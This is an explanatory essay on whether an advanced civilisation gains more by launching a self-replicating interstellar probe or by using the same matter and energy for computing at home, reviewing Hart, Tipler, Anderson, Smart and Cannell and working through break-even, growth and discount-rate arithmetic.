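# Sending a colonising probe or staying home to compute: the information-return argument

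## Colonising probes and computing at home

A colonising probe is a spacecraft that reaches another star, builds industry there from local matter, and can make and launch copies of itself. Nobody has built one, but astronomers and engineers have studied the idea since the 1970s, partly as a way to explore the galaxy and partly for what it implies about other civilisations.

A civilisation that could build such a probe could instead use the same ten tonnes of matter, and the energy needed to send them to a nearby star, for a computer in its own planetary system. In this comparison, "home" means that system and all the computing that runs in it. The probe never returns but may multiply, while the computer starts work immediately and its results reach the builders within hours at most.

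Ten tonnes is a round but realistic figure for a probe's mass. In *Eternity in six hours*, a study of how far a civilisation could spread and how few resources it would need, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated launch masses of 15 tonnes for a probe with a fusion engine and 35 tonnes for one with a fission engine. At a tenth of the speed of light, a ten-tonne probe has about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what humanity consumes in three days.

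### How a self-replicating probe works

The theory of machines that copy themselves goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In one of his models, the machine carries a long coded description. It follows the description as instructions to build a second machine, then copies the description and attaches the copy to the new machine. Many writers call the spacefaring version a "von Neumann probe", although Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, found no evidence that he ever applied the idea to interstellar travel.

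Freitas (1980) made the first engineering estimate for a complete probe in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*. He began with Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society design for a craft that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light-years away. He then enlarged the design so that the craft could stop and reproduce.

His probe takes on fuel in orbit around Jupiter and leaves with a mass of about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it fusion fuel. Its largest stage burns for four years and brings it to 12 per cent of the speed of light. It then coasts for 43 years. Near the target it drops the empty stage, turns to face backwards and fires the remaining stages for another four years to slow to ordinary interplanetary speed.

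Braking takes a lot of fuel because the craft has to carry its braking fuel all the way, and needs more fuel at launch to accelerate that load. For a fusion-powered ship travelling at a tenth of light speed, Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, calculated that the fuel would weigh about twice as much as the ship if it only had to speed up, and about nine times as much if it also had to slow down. The extra fuel needed for braking is much greater at higher speeds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part that does the copying, weighs 30 grams. Stopping it from 80 per cent of light speed with a fusion rocket takes a craft of 13.6 tonnes. They chose 30 grams by comparison with acorns and other natural replicators, so it is a guess about what future engineering might allow. Their upper limit, 500 tonnes, comes from Freitas's design.

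At its destination, Freitas's probe enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne package, the "seed". Robots mine and refine the moon's surface material while floating factories extract fuel from the planet's atmosphere. Over 500 years the seed grows into a full factory. The factory then builds one probe every 500 years, each with its own seed, and sends it towards another star.

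Later estimates of the copying time are much shorter. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, Ellery (2022) proposes a probe that prints its own parts from material mined from asteroids, which should supply metals, ceramics and volatile substances in many planetary systems. He suggests that copying would take a few years at most. 3D-printed electric motors support his case, but he has no example yet of a machine that prints all of itself. Freitas assumed technology about ten times better than that of 1980. Both figures are therefore informed guesses, and they differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

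The number of probes grows quickly in either case. In Ellery's formula, generation *i* contains (1 + *r*)^*i* probes if each probe makes *r* copies. With two copies each, the first three generations contain 3, 9 and 27 probes, and the total after 24 generations is 424 billion, more than the Milky Way's roughly 250 billion stars.

The last step is signalling home. Freitas and Merkle recount that the physicist Paul Davies imagined a machine that would grow a radio antenna from local materials. A colony with its own industry could build a far larger transmitter than any probe could carry. Messages can also travel from home to the probe. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, argued in 1980 that such a machine never becomes obsolete, because its owners can radio it the plans for newer devices. *More Recent Developments*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, reproduces the passage.

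### The Hart–Tipler reasoning

Hart and Tipler used journeys of this kind to argue that no other civilisation exists in the galaxy. Hart started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He imagined a civilisation that sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and whose colonies later send out expeditions of their own. If the ships travel at a tenth of light speed and the colonies don't pause between trips, the frontier crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. If each colony waits about as long as a voyage takes before launching again, the time doubles to 1.3 million years. The galaxy is about ten billion years old, which is about 7,700 times as long.

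Hart had expeditions and colonies in mind, but Tipler replaced them with self-replicating machines. Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, observed that this avoided the cost and fragility of living passengers. Tipler estimated that filling the galaxy would take 300 million years, much longer than Hart had estimated. Whether probes could fill the galaxy does not depend much on their speed. The astronomer Jason Wright has calculated that probes no faster than the Voyager spacecraft would still reach every star within two billion years, according to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar flight.

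The Fermi paradox is the tension between all this available time and the absence of any sign of settlers. Hart and Tipler resolved it by concluding that the settlers do not exist. Others have looked for reasons why existing civilisations might not have come, or might have come unnoticed. Ellery concedes that nobody has mapped the solar system finely enough to rule out a small probe among the asteroids.

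Cost used to be an obvious reason not to send probes to other stars. Building a separate probe for every star would be enormously expensive for an agent (a civilisation, or anything else with goals and the means to pursue them). If the probes can replicate themselves, the agent pays for only the first few. The rest go out, in Tipler's words as quoted by Centauri Dreams, "with no further expense to the original species". *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) also argues that the expanding mission covers its own costs with the resources it finds.

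Once time and cost no longer seemed to be obstacles, it became hard to explain why anyone would not send probes. Any explanation has to hold for every civilisation at all times, because a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. Hart illustrated this with imaginary inhabitants of Vega who prefer spiritual contemplation to travel. Their preference might explain why no Vegans came to Earth in 600,000 BC, but not why none came in 599,000 BC, by which time their interests may have changed, or why nobody came from Sirius or Altair.

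Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would refuse to build machines that might mutate and multiply out of control. Ellery thinks the machines are too useful for that fear to prevail everywhere. His reasons for sending them include reconnaissance before migration, the advantage of arriving first, and insurance against a disaster at home. He finds only one reason not to send them, "indifference to information growth". The writers who argue for staying at home, however, assume an agent that cares a great deal about information.

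### What a computer needs

A computer needs matter for the components that hold and change its states, energy to change them, and a way to shed heat. Nearly all the energy it draws becomes heat, and if the heat cannot escape, the machine warms until it stops working. On Earth, air and water carry the heat away. In space, a computer can only radiate it from its surface, so some of the ten tonnes would have to go into radiators and power collectors instead of processors.

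A Dyson shell is a hypothetical structure, or swarm of structures, that surrounds a star and captures its light. Around a star like the Sun, it would collect about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and have to re-emit that energy as infrared radiation, at wavelengths that Ellery puts near 10 micrometres. Physics also limits how much computing a given mass and power supply can do, though present machines are far below that limit.

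Unlike a launch, which uses its energy once, a computer draws power for as long as it runs. The energy needed to accelerate ten tonnes to a tenth of the speed of light would run a one-gigawatt computing centre for about 140 years. A colony at another star could also build computers, and would have the star's whole output available and a cold sky to absorb waste heat, but the results would have to travel back home.

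### Return delay and resource ratio

Nothing travels faster than light, which limits both the probe's trip out and its signal's trip back. Voyager 1 left Earth in 1977 and reached a distance of one light-day in November 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*. It had stopped returning data a few days earlier, and the engineers looking for the fault had to wait two days for the answer to each command. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away, about 1,500 times as far, so a command and its reply would take 8.4 years. A craft at Voyager's speed would need about 74,000 years to get there.

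The return delay, written *D*, is the time from launch to the first useful signal at home. It is the sum of the travel time, the building time and the signal time:

*D* = *d*/*v* + *B* + *d*/*c*

Here *d* is the distance, *v* the probe's average speed, *B* the time the probe spends building before it has anything to report, and *c* the speed of light. For Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed, travel takes 42 years and the signal takes 4.2 years to return, so *D* is about 46 years plus the building time. A faster probe shortens only the travel time. Even with no building time, *D* cannot fall below 8.4 years for this star.

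Whether building time delays the first useful results depends on what counts as useful. Freitas's craft carries smaller probes that could survey the planets of Barnard's star soon after arrival. The journey takes 51 years and the signal six, so the first pictures would reach home after about 57 years. Results that only the finished factory can produce would take about 557 years, or little more than 60 if the factory takes a few years to build, as Ellery expects.

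A probe can deliver a large amount of data even if the data takes a long time to arrive. Centauri Dreams compares a physical probe to a truck full of DVDs, which moves more data per hour than a fibre-optic cable but delivers none of it until the truck arrives. Engineers distinguish latency, the wait for one answer, from throughput, the amount of work done or data moved per unit of time.

The resource ratio, *R*, is the resources gained at the destination divided by the resources spent on the probe, with both in the same unit. It can be very large. Freitas cites masses of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ kilograms for the largest comets, so a ten-tonne probe whose colony eventually used up one of them would have an *R* of at least ten trillion by mass. The figure is different if resources are measured in energy. In one second, a star like the Sun emits about ninety million times the kinetic energy of a ten-tonne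 probe travelling at a tenth of light speed. But a newly landed probe has gained almost nothing, and *R* rises only as the colony grows, so a value of *R* should be given with a date.

*R* also does not specify where anyone can use the resources. Tipler wrote in *More Recent Developments* that once a self-replicating machine has arrived, "the entire resources of that solar system become available to the intelligent species" that controls it. They are available in the sense that the species can tell the machine from home what to do with them, but they remain at the other star.

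### What the launcher may want

Much therefore depends on why the agent would send a probe. It may want knowledge at home, such as pictures of a planet, the results of a search for life, or the answer to a calculation that a colony has run on its own star's power. Information return is anything a probe or its colony sends back that home can use. It was the purpose of Project Daedalus and of the messenger probe that Ronald Bracewell proposed in 1960, which would wait in another planetary system and try to contact any inhabitants. An agent with this aim gains nothing from the probe until the signal arrives, and the colony's wealth matters to it only if that wealth improves what the signal contains.

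An agent may instead want resources sent home, such as metal or fuel for its own industry. A radio signal cannot deliver those, so the colony has to load them onto a ship, accelerate it and brake it at the other end. On Hart's figures, each tonne sent at a tenth of light speed needs about nine tonnes of fuel at departure.

The agent may instead want something to exist at the destination, whether or not news of it ever reaches home. Ellery mentions seeding planets with life, building habitats for later colonists, and even printing human beings on arrival. A second settlement would also provide insurance against a disaster at home, as long as it survived. For an agent that wants only this, signal time doesn't matter, although travel and building time still determine when the settlement begins. A single probe can serve several of these aims at different times. For example, a probe sent ahead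 of a migration has to report on the planets first, and may then spend centuries preparing one of them.

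## The argument for keeping the probe at home

The information-return argument is that a probe is not worth sending to learn about another star, because the sender could compute at home whatever the probe would return, and would have the answer sooner. The argument draws mainly on three writers: Poul Anderson, a science fiction novelist; John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating change; and Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and artificial intelligence. Each supplies only part of it, and Anderson and Smart disagree about how much there is to learn at other stars.

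### Late reports, and too many of them

Anderson made his case in a 1986 letter to the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, which Centauri Dreams quotes. He accepted Hart and Tipler's point that a single civilisation could fill the galaxy with its machines, but he doubted that humans were the only technological species. So he looked for a practical reason why expansion would stop.

Anderson imagined a stable civilisation whose members live for a very long time and explore the nearest stars first. As the frontier moves outwards, its reports take longer to come back. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a report from the far side could be tens of thousands of years old when it arrived. He thought most information would be hopelessly out of date by the time it crossed such distances.

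How much the age of a report matters depends on its subject. A mountain range looks much the same after a thousand years, while a technological civilisation may have disappeared. The delay is a small problem close to home, since a report from a star 20 light-years away is only 20 years old when it arrives. The delay is therefore a reason to stop expanding at some distance, but a weak reason never to send the first probe.

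Anderson also expected the data from so many stars to overwhelm the civilisation's capacity to process it. Hart counted about 100 stars within 20 light-years. At the same density, there would be about 2,700 within 60 light-years and 12,500 within 100, since the number grows with the cube of the distance. Anderson thought each planet would take a lot of study because every one is "a world, replete with mysteries and surprises". A planet with life would keep providing new material as the life evolved. He concluded that civilisations stay busy within a few score light-years of home.

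Whether the data would overwhelm them depends on how fast computing at home grows. Suppose that probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light without pausing, and that each star sends back about the same amount of data. The first reports from 20 light-years away arrive after 220 years, and the first from 60 light-years away after 660 years. In the 440 years between, the number of stars sending data grows 27-fold. The civilisation could keep up by doubling its processing capacity about once every 90 years, which is very slow compared with computing on Earth so far. Anderson's limit therefore applies to a civilisation whose computing has almost stopped growing, whereas Smart and Cannell both expect computing to grow quickly.

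If home did have more data than it could process, there would be a good case for keeping the probe's ten tonnes there and using them for another computer, which would help clear the backlog that a probe would add to. The exception would be a probe that found something more valuable than anything already in the backlog.

Anderson's other objection was that every line of probes would eventually die out. He argued that quantum mechanics guarantees some errors in copying their programs, and that these would build up over the generations because there would be no natural selection to remove the harmful ones. If each probe travels 20 light-years before copying itself, crossing the galaxy takes about 5,000 generations, so the copying would have to be very accurate. A probe could catch errors by carrying several copies of its program and comparing them.

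One reader of Centauri Dreams replied that machines which copy themselves with errors would be subject to natural selection after all. Mutants that put all their resources into copying would outnumber the probes that also explored and reported home. For an agent that wants information, this is worse than Anderson's own version, because the colonies would multiply but send nothing home. Another reader, who posts as Eniac, thought accurate copying would be easy to ensure. He found it harder to believe that expansion would start and then stop, since colonies light-years apart would each have to give it up separately.

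### Denser computing and a sky with few surprises

Anderson's explorers stop because they have too much to learn, whereas in Smart's account advanced civilisations lose interest in other stars because they would find too little new information there.

Smart's transcension hypothesis is that advanced civilisations turn to ever denser computing instead of spreading through space. He published a first version in 2002. According to Giulio Prisco's summary in *Practical Cosmology* (2002), Smart suggested that civilisations learn how to leave ordinary space-time soon after they learn how to contact or reach other stars, and that they choose to leave. If the interval is short, few probes would set out. But one probe would be enough, so Smart also needs to explain why nobody would launch one in that time.

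Smart (2009), in *Evo Devo Universe?*, bases part of his argument on a trend he calls STEM compression, after space, time, energy and matter. He argues that the most complex systems in the universe have become steadily smaller and faster, from galaxies to stars, planets with life, cities and now computers. More energy flows through each gram of the newer systems, and they need less space, time, energy and matter for each computation. He expects the trend to continue until intelligence occupies something like a black hole.

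His figures for energy come from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who estimated how much usable energy passes through one gram of various systems each second. The figure is 2 ergs (an erg is a small unit of energy) for the Sun, 900 for plants, 150,000 for the human brain and 100 billion for the Pentium II, a computer processor of the 1990s.

These numbers rise, but they are a poor measure of intelligence. The processor scores nearly 700,000 times as high as the brain, although a brain could do many things that no computer of the 1990s could. Smart calls it a measure of "dynamic complexity", or capacity to learn, as distinct from structural complexity. He also says the idea of STEM compression needs to become much more quantitative before anyone can validate it.

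Even if computing does become denser, an agent could build the same dense computers at another star. Compression would also reduce the energy needed to launch a probe, since the payload could shrink towards something like Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. So the trend by itself doesn't explain why nobody launches probes, and Smart needs his other claim, that there is little left to learn from other stars.

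Smart introduces that claim with the example of mapping the Earth. The Earth's surface has a fixed area, so exploration produced fewer surprises once people had mapped all of it well. He thinks astronomy is going the same way, and he relies on a 1981 estimate by the astronomer Martin Harwit. Harwit considered how often new observations turn up kinds of phenomena that astronomers already know. If most finds are repeats, few kinds are left to discover. Biologists use similar methods to estimate how many species exist. By Harwit's estimate, as Smart reports it, discoveries of new kinds of astronomical phenomena could become very rare as early as 2200.

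Smart concludes that outer space is becoming "increasingly information poor" and that intelligence will turn to "inner space", where it can run simulations. He adds that advanced machines will become good at predicting systems simpler than themselves but will still be unable to predict their own inventions. If he is right, most of what is new to a civilisation will come from the civilisation itself, and it will learn little from stars and uninhabited planets because they are much simpler.

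However, Harwit's estimate is about kinds of things, and we could not use a complete list of kinds to work out what is on a particular planet. A biologist who knew every type of ecosystem on Earth would still have to visit a given forest to learn which animals live there. Smart himself says astronomy has far fewer possible forms than biology. We can therefore learn little from the estimate about the living planets Anderson had in mind.

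Smart recognises that other civilisations are a further exception. In a 2021 essay, he describes the knowledge of each civilisation as "locally unique, finite and incomplete". Another civilisation would then know things that the home civilisation had not worked out, and a probe might learn them. Smart instead expects civilisations to compare their knowledge after each has entered a state like a black hole. He says that a few astrophysicists have speculated that such states would allow instant connections. If they are wrong, his view that each civilisation's knowledge is incomplete is a reason to send a probe.

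In a comment on Crowdsignal's poll *Is space exploration a good use of taxpayer money?*, an anonymous poster called iPan, who credits no other author, applies this kind of reasoning to probes. iPan argues that a probe able to improve its own intelligence during the flight would turn inwards soon after leaving, just as its builders did. A simpler probe, iPan says, "would not be sent for information-theoretic reasons", because distant parts of the universe would be an "informational desert" to the senders.

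Freitas's probe would be one of the simpler kind, since it copies itself without becoming more intelligent. The only argument for keeping it at home is that it would find nothing worth knowing. The comment states the conclusion clearly but adds no evidence for that claim, which is the part most in doubt.

Smart calls the wider theory behind the transcension hypothesis a "just so" story until others can evaluate it more objectively, and he describes the hypothesis itself as even more speculative. He thinks searches for extraterrestrial signals could test it in the coming decades. The Crowdsignal comment suggests looking for planets whose weak radio leakage suddenly stops. One such planet would prove little, because its inhabitants might have switched to cables or died out.

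### What else the ten tonnes could do

In 2011, Cannell framed the argument in terms of opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that a choice rules out. He believed that humanity could already mount an expedition to a nearby star, but that spending the same resources on better semiconductors would do far more good. The expedition's benefits would arrive late, and he thought any realistic discounting would make them too small to justify the cost.

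A discount rate is the percentage by which an agent reduces the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 3 per cent, a benefit that arrives after 46 years, the shortest return delay for Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed, counts for about a quarter of its full value. At the same rate, the work of Freitas's finished factory, due after about 557 years, would have to be worth 14 million times as much as a benefit today to count equally. The result depends heavily on the rate, and an agent that does not discount at all would count both benefits in full.

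Cannell went further and argued that sending a probe means giving up more with every advance in computing. As computers become faster and denser, each tonne of hardware does more computation. Minds that run on them also think faster, so the same number of years feels longer. He concluded that the speed of light pushes complexity inwards, and that the case for staying at home might keep getting stronger indefinitely.

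He is right that sending the probe means giving up more results as computers improve. Ten tonnes of computers running for 46 years provide 460 tonne-years of computing, which people at home give up before they hear anything from Proxima Centauri. If engineers make computers ten times as productive per tonne, people at home give up ten times as many results.

But home can radio the designs for the better computers to the colony, as Tipler pointed out. Each tonne of computers there would then also do ten times as much work, so the balance between what home gives up and what the colony eventually produces would hardly change. Home would still get more done before the first signal arrived, which matters a great deal if the colony is working on the same problems, but much less if it is sending pictures of a planet that nobody at home can see.

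Cannell's example is also a civilisation that lives on one planet. The launch would use as much energy as humanity consumes in three days, which is a serious burden for us, but a civilisation with a Dyson shell would collect that much from its star in about 11 nanoseconds. Robert Bradbury took the idea of computing at home to an extreme with the "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested Dyson shells, each running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Losing ten tonnes would make almost no difference to a civilisation with a machine of that size.

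Sending the probe might still be a mistake for such a civilisation. If every extra tonne of computers is as useful as the one before, ten tonnes are worth the same however many computers the civilisation already has, and the probe has to return something worth more. More likely, extra computers become less useful once there are a great many. Ten more tonnes would then make almost no difference at home, but the colony's computing would be worth little too, because home would already have plenty. The probe's observations could keep their value, since more computers would not necessarily supply them.

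### The argument as five steps

Put together, the pieces make the following argument:

1. The probe is worth only the information it returns.
2. Home could compute that information.
3. Home would finish first.
4. The probe's matter and energy would make a material difference to home's computing.
5. So the probe should stay at home.

If the first three statements are completely true, the fourth is hardly needed. The probe would bring back nothing that home didn't already have, so even a tiny amount of resources spent on it would be wasted. The fourth matters when there is some doubt about the second. Suppose sending a probe reduces what home can produce by a billionth. A one-in-a-million chance of a discovery worth a thousandth of home's total production would make up for that loss. An agent with a very large home therefore needs to be almost certain that the probe would find nothing new before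 it can rule out sending one.

None of the three writers offers much support for the first step, although Anderson and Smart both treat exploration as a way of gathering information. Smart says that intelligence turns inwards in its "search for novel, valuable information", so he judges outer space by what can be learned there. Cannell's comparison is broader, because the returns on an expedition could include matter and energy as well as knowledge. An agent that wants a settlement for its own sake would reject the first step.

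The second step comes from Smart. Cannell doesn't need it, since he can accept that the expedition would learn something new and still argue that better semiconductors are worth more. Anderson's letter counts against the step, because if every planet is full of surprises, a civilisation that stays home cannot simply work out what is there.

Smart and Cannell both cite the speed of electronic minds to support the third step. Smart estimates that signals are about ten million times faster in a computer than in the brain. But a faster computer at home still will not reach the right answer if it lacks a crucial measurement, so the third step depends on the second.

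Cannell is the main source for the fourth step, and Anderson's backlog of unprocessed data gives it some support. Smart's trend is less helpful than it may seem, because it implies both that ten tonnes of computers will do more and more work, making them more valuable, and that any given task at home will need less and less matter, making them easier to spare.

None of these writers supplies the whole argument, and their contributions do not fit together easily. Anyone who adopts Smart's view that there is little left to learn from space has to give up Anderson's reason for the backlog, which is that there is too much to learn from it. A more consistent version would leave out the second step and combine Anderson with Cannell. On this version, the probe could find valuable things, but there is already so much to do at home that the resources are better used there for now. This is easier to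 defend because it does not depend on predicting what is on distant planets, but its conclusion is weaker because priorities can change.

### Never launching and launching later

An agent that decides not to send a probe today may be deciding never to send one or only to wait, and the arguments for these two decisions are different.

One good reason to wait is that later probes may be faster. A probe that leaves now at a tenth of light speed reaches Proxima Centauri in 42 years. If engineers could double its speed after ten more years of work, the new probe would arrive 31 years from now, 11 years before the old one. But no probe can make the journey in less than 4.2 years, so an agent that could already travel at a tenth of light speed would never arrive sooner by waiting more than about 38 years.

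Another reason to wait is that while computing at home is improving quickly, the ten tonnes may be more useful there than on a probe. But a planetary system has limited matter and power, and when growth slows, the opportunity cost that Cannell described will rise more slowly too. A colony could then provide a second star's energy and materials, though home could use them only through the signals the colony sent back.

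Of the three writers, Smart makes the strongest case for never launching, because he expects civilisations to leave the visible universe before they need a second star. Cannell thinks expansion may never become the better choice, but that would require the gains at home to continue without end. In Anderson's account, civilisations launch probes and later stop.

The difference between delaying a probe and never sending one is especially important for the Fermi paradox. If a civilisation could build probes a billion years ago but waited a million years to send any, they would still have filled the galaxy about 700 million years ago, even on Tipler's slow estimate of 300 million years. A delay that seems enormous to the civilisation would therefore do almost nothing to explain why there are no visitors here. Only a permanent refusal by every civilisation would meet Hart's requirement.

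## When a probe overtakes computing at home

We can use arithmetic to test two steps of the information-return argument, that computing at home would finish first and that the probe's matter and energy would make a material difference at home. Each depends on the return on an investment. A commenter on Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) doubted that an advanced economy would have much incentive to send a machine that never comes back.

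Alpha Centauri, the triple star that includes Proxima, is 4.37 light-years away. A ten-tonne probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach it in 43.7 years. Adding ten years to build the probe and 4.4 for its signal to reach home gives a return delay *D* of about 58 years.

### What a launch costs

The kinetic energy of a probe of mass *m* is

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*²

where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At everyday speeds this comes to the familiar ½*mv*², but it rises without limit as *v* approaches *c*. The table also shows how much of a ten-tonne probe is left once it has braked.

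| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Energy for ten tonnes | Mass left after braking with a fusion rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1*c* | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ J | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ J | 3 tonnes |
| 0.5*c* | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ J | 1.4 × 10²⁰ J | 15 kilograms |
| 0.99*c* | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 5.5 × 10²¹ J | 0.2 micrograms |

The last column uses the exhaust speed that Armstrong and Sandberg derive for fusion, 8.4 per cent of the speed of light. Braking fuel makes up about 70 per cent of the craft's mass at a tenth of light speed, and almost all of it at half of light speed.

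These figures leave out the fuel for speeding up, because Armstrong and Sandberg keep the launcher at home. It could be a coilgun, which pushes the probe along a line of magnets, or a laser or particle beam. They assume that half of the launcher's energy becomes the probe's kinetic energy, and that the collectors around the Sun turn a third of the light into usable power. Each joule of kinetic energy therefore takes six joules of sunlight.

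The launcher could take far more resources to build than the probe. A coilgun that accelerated the probe to a tenth of light speed at a thousand times Earth's gravity would need a barrel 46 million kilometres long, about Mercury's closest distance to the Sun. A beam launcher needs no barrel, and either kind of launcher can send many probes.

Dust adds to the resources needed, since some probes will hit a grain and be lost. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine an unshielded craft that can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of a grenade. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much energy, and they would send 40 probes to each galaxy so that one arrives. At a tenth of light speed, the grain would have to be about 1,200 times heavier. But dust is much denser between the stars of a galaxy than between galaxies, so a sender might still want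 some spares.

Even so, they calculate that sending two fusion probes to each of 762 million galaxies would use only six hours of the Sun's output. This assumes a 30-gram replicator. With a 500-tonne replicator, the project would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output.

Including the sixfold losses, the launch to Alpha Centauri would use about 70 nanoseconds of the Sun's output. The ten tonnes launched are about 4 × 10⁻²⁴ of the mass of the planets.

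The energy a probe needs is much harder to dismiss for a civilisation like ours. *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* (Millis 2011) estimates that humanity could send ten tonnes to Alpha Centauri on a 75-year mission in about the year 2500, counting only the kinetic energy. That is only about one day of humanity's present energy consumption, but Millis expects space missions to get a small share of the world's energy. *First Interstellar Missions, Considering Energy and Incessant Obsolescence* (Millis 2010) puts that share at about a millionth, based on the Space Shuttle's share of US energy use. A civilisation that gave the mission higher priority could launch much sooner.

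### The break-even time

The cost has to be compared with what the same resources would have produced at home. Suppose that a unit of resources does the same amount of useful work per year in either place. The resources kept at home start work at once, and after *t* years they have produced *t* units. The colony has *R* times as many resources, but its results only start to arrive after *D* years, so by then home has received *R*(*t* − *D*) units from it. The two totals are equal when *t* = *R*(*t* − *D*), which gives the break-even time:

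*t* = *DR*/(*R* − 1)

If *R* is 1 or less, the colony never catches up. If *R* is 2, the colony takes as long to catch up as it took to report, and breaks even after 116 years. If *R* is 10, it breaks even after about 64.5 years.

When *R* is large, break-even comes almost as soon as the first signal arrives. The extra wait is *D*/(*R* − 1), because the colony has to match 58 years of work by a small amount of hardware and works *R* times as fast as that hardware. For an *R* of a million, the extra wait is half an hour.

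The formula is biased towards staying home in one respect. It treats all the resources used for the probe as a machine that would have kept working forever, but some of those resources are launch energy, which could have been used only once at home.

The size of home does not appear in the formula either, so the fourth step of the argument is irrelevant as long as every unit of resources is equally useful.

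For a particular task, home's total computing power does matter. Suppose that home and the colony each use the whole output of a Sun-like star, and that the colony's first results reach home in year 58. Home will finish any calculation that takes it less than 58 years without the colony's help. But if a calculation would take home 200 years alone and the two can divide it freely, they will complete it in year 129. So the third step, that home would finish first, holds for shorter tasks but fails for longer ones that can be split up.

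### Growth at home

The comparison changes if the resources kept at home can multiply, because their output goes into building more machines. If they grow at a continuous rate *g*, they increase by a factor of *e*^(*gD*) by the time the first signal arrives. Home is then ahead only if this factor is greater than *R*, or in other words if

*g* > ln(*R*)/*D*

A Sun-like star emits about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. That is 2.6 × 10¹⁵ times the probe's kinetic energy, or 4.4 × 10¹⁴ times if launch losses are included. So 10¹⁵ is a reasonable value of *R* for a colony that captures its star's whole output for one year. The natural logarithm of 10¹⁵ is 34.5, and dividing by 58 gives a continuous growth rate of about 0.6 a year. Home's resources would have to grow by about 81 per cent each year for 58 years, doubling every 14 months.

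| *R* | Wait between first signal and break-even, without growth | Growth rate at which home stays ahead | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 years | 0.012 a year | 58 years |
| 10 | 6.5 years | 0.04 a year | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 3 weeks | 0.12 a year | 5.8 years |
| 10⁶ | 30 minutes | 0.24 a year | 2.9 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 microseconds | 0.6 a year | 14 months |

World energy production grew much more slowly than that, by 1.9 per cent a year between 1980 and 2007 according to Millis. At that rate, ten tonnes would become about 30 in 58 years. Computers have improved much faster, but if home can radio better designs to the colony, only growth in the amount of hardware and power counts towards *g*.

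For the colony to grow from three tonnes to a full set of collectors in ten years, its self-copying machines have to double about every two months. The same machines could double that quickly at home, much faster than once every 14 months, as long as there was unused matter and sunlight. This seems a strong reason to keep the ten tonnes at home.

But growth this fast soon uses up the available matter and energy. Suppose home has only 100 tonnes of these machines, and they double every two months until they capture all of the Sun's light, which takes about ten years. Sending ten tonnes away at the start delays that point by nine days. The total loss is nine days of a whole star's output, and a colony with a similar star makes up for it nine days after its full output starts to reach home. Fast growth therefore makes staying home the better choice only if it lasts for most of the 58 years,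 and a planetary system has too little matter and energy for that.

### Discounting and distance

A discount rate has the same effect as growth. If an agent discounts later benefits at a rate *r*, the colony's output is worth *Re*^(−*rD*) times home's, so the probe is worth sending only if *r* is below ln(*R*)/*D*. Only the higher of the two rates matters, because an agent will reinvest its output if the growth rate exceeds its discount rate, and will otherwise use it straight away.

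For smaller values of *R*, a discount rate also delays break-even. The formula becomes

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[(*R* − 1)/(*Re*^(−*rD*) − 1)]

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and an *R* of 10, the probe breaks even after 83 years instead of 64.5. If *R* is 5, it never breaks even, because the colony's output loses more than four-fifths of its value during the delay.

Distance matters much more than the size of the return. For a star 50,000 light-years away, *D* is about 550,000 years at a tenth of light speed. With the same *R* of 10¹⁵, computing at home is better at any rate above 0.0063 per cent a year, equivalent to doubling every 11,000 years. An agent that discounts the future probably uses a higher rate than that.

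The same formula gives the greatest distance at which a launch is worthwhile. This is about 100 light-years at a discount rate of 3 per cent and about 3,100 light-years at 0.1 per cent. The first figure is close to Anderson's limit of several tens of light-years, which he derived differently. A colony a million times as rich would extend the 3 per cent limit by only about 40 light-years.

Only the first probe uses resources from home, so even a report from the far side of the galaxy requires no more of them. For an agent that does not discount the future, the first launch could bring in the output of 250 billion stars instead of one.

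For an agent with a discount rate of 3 per cent, settling every star would be worth only about eight times as much as settling Alpha Centauri alone, assuming stars are as common everywhere as Hart found them near the Sun. The number of stars grows with the cube of the distance, but the value of each star's reports falls exponentially, so most of the value comes from stars within a few dozen light-years.

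### Doubts about the replicator

All these returns depend on a machine that nobody has built. Another reader of Centauri Dreams objected that we do not know whether any real device could survive the journey and keep copying itself, and that even sufficiently advanced builders could not make such a device if it is impossible.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, tried to design a self-replicating probe with existing or nearly existing technology. Their probe would weigh less than 100 kilograms and mine asteroids in the solar system. It could copy about 70 per cent of its own mass, mostly mechanical parts. It would have to bring its chips, sensors and solar cells from Earth, because the machines that print such parts are too heavy and complicated for it to copy. It would stop replicating when this supply ran out.

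A large *R* requires a colony that can make everything it needs, including its chips. Suppose that each finished machine needs 30 per cent of its mass in imported parts, and that the three tonnes that reach Alpha Centauri are all such parts. The colony could then grow to about ten tonnes, the same mass that home launched. *R* would be about 1, and the colony would never overtake home, or only after an extremely long time.

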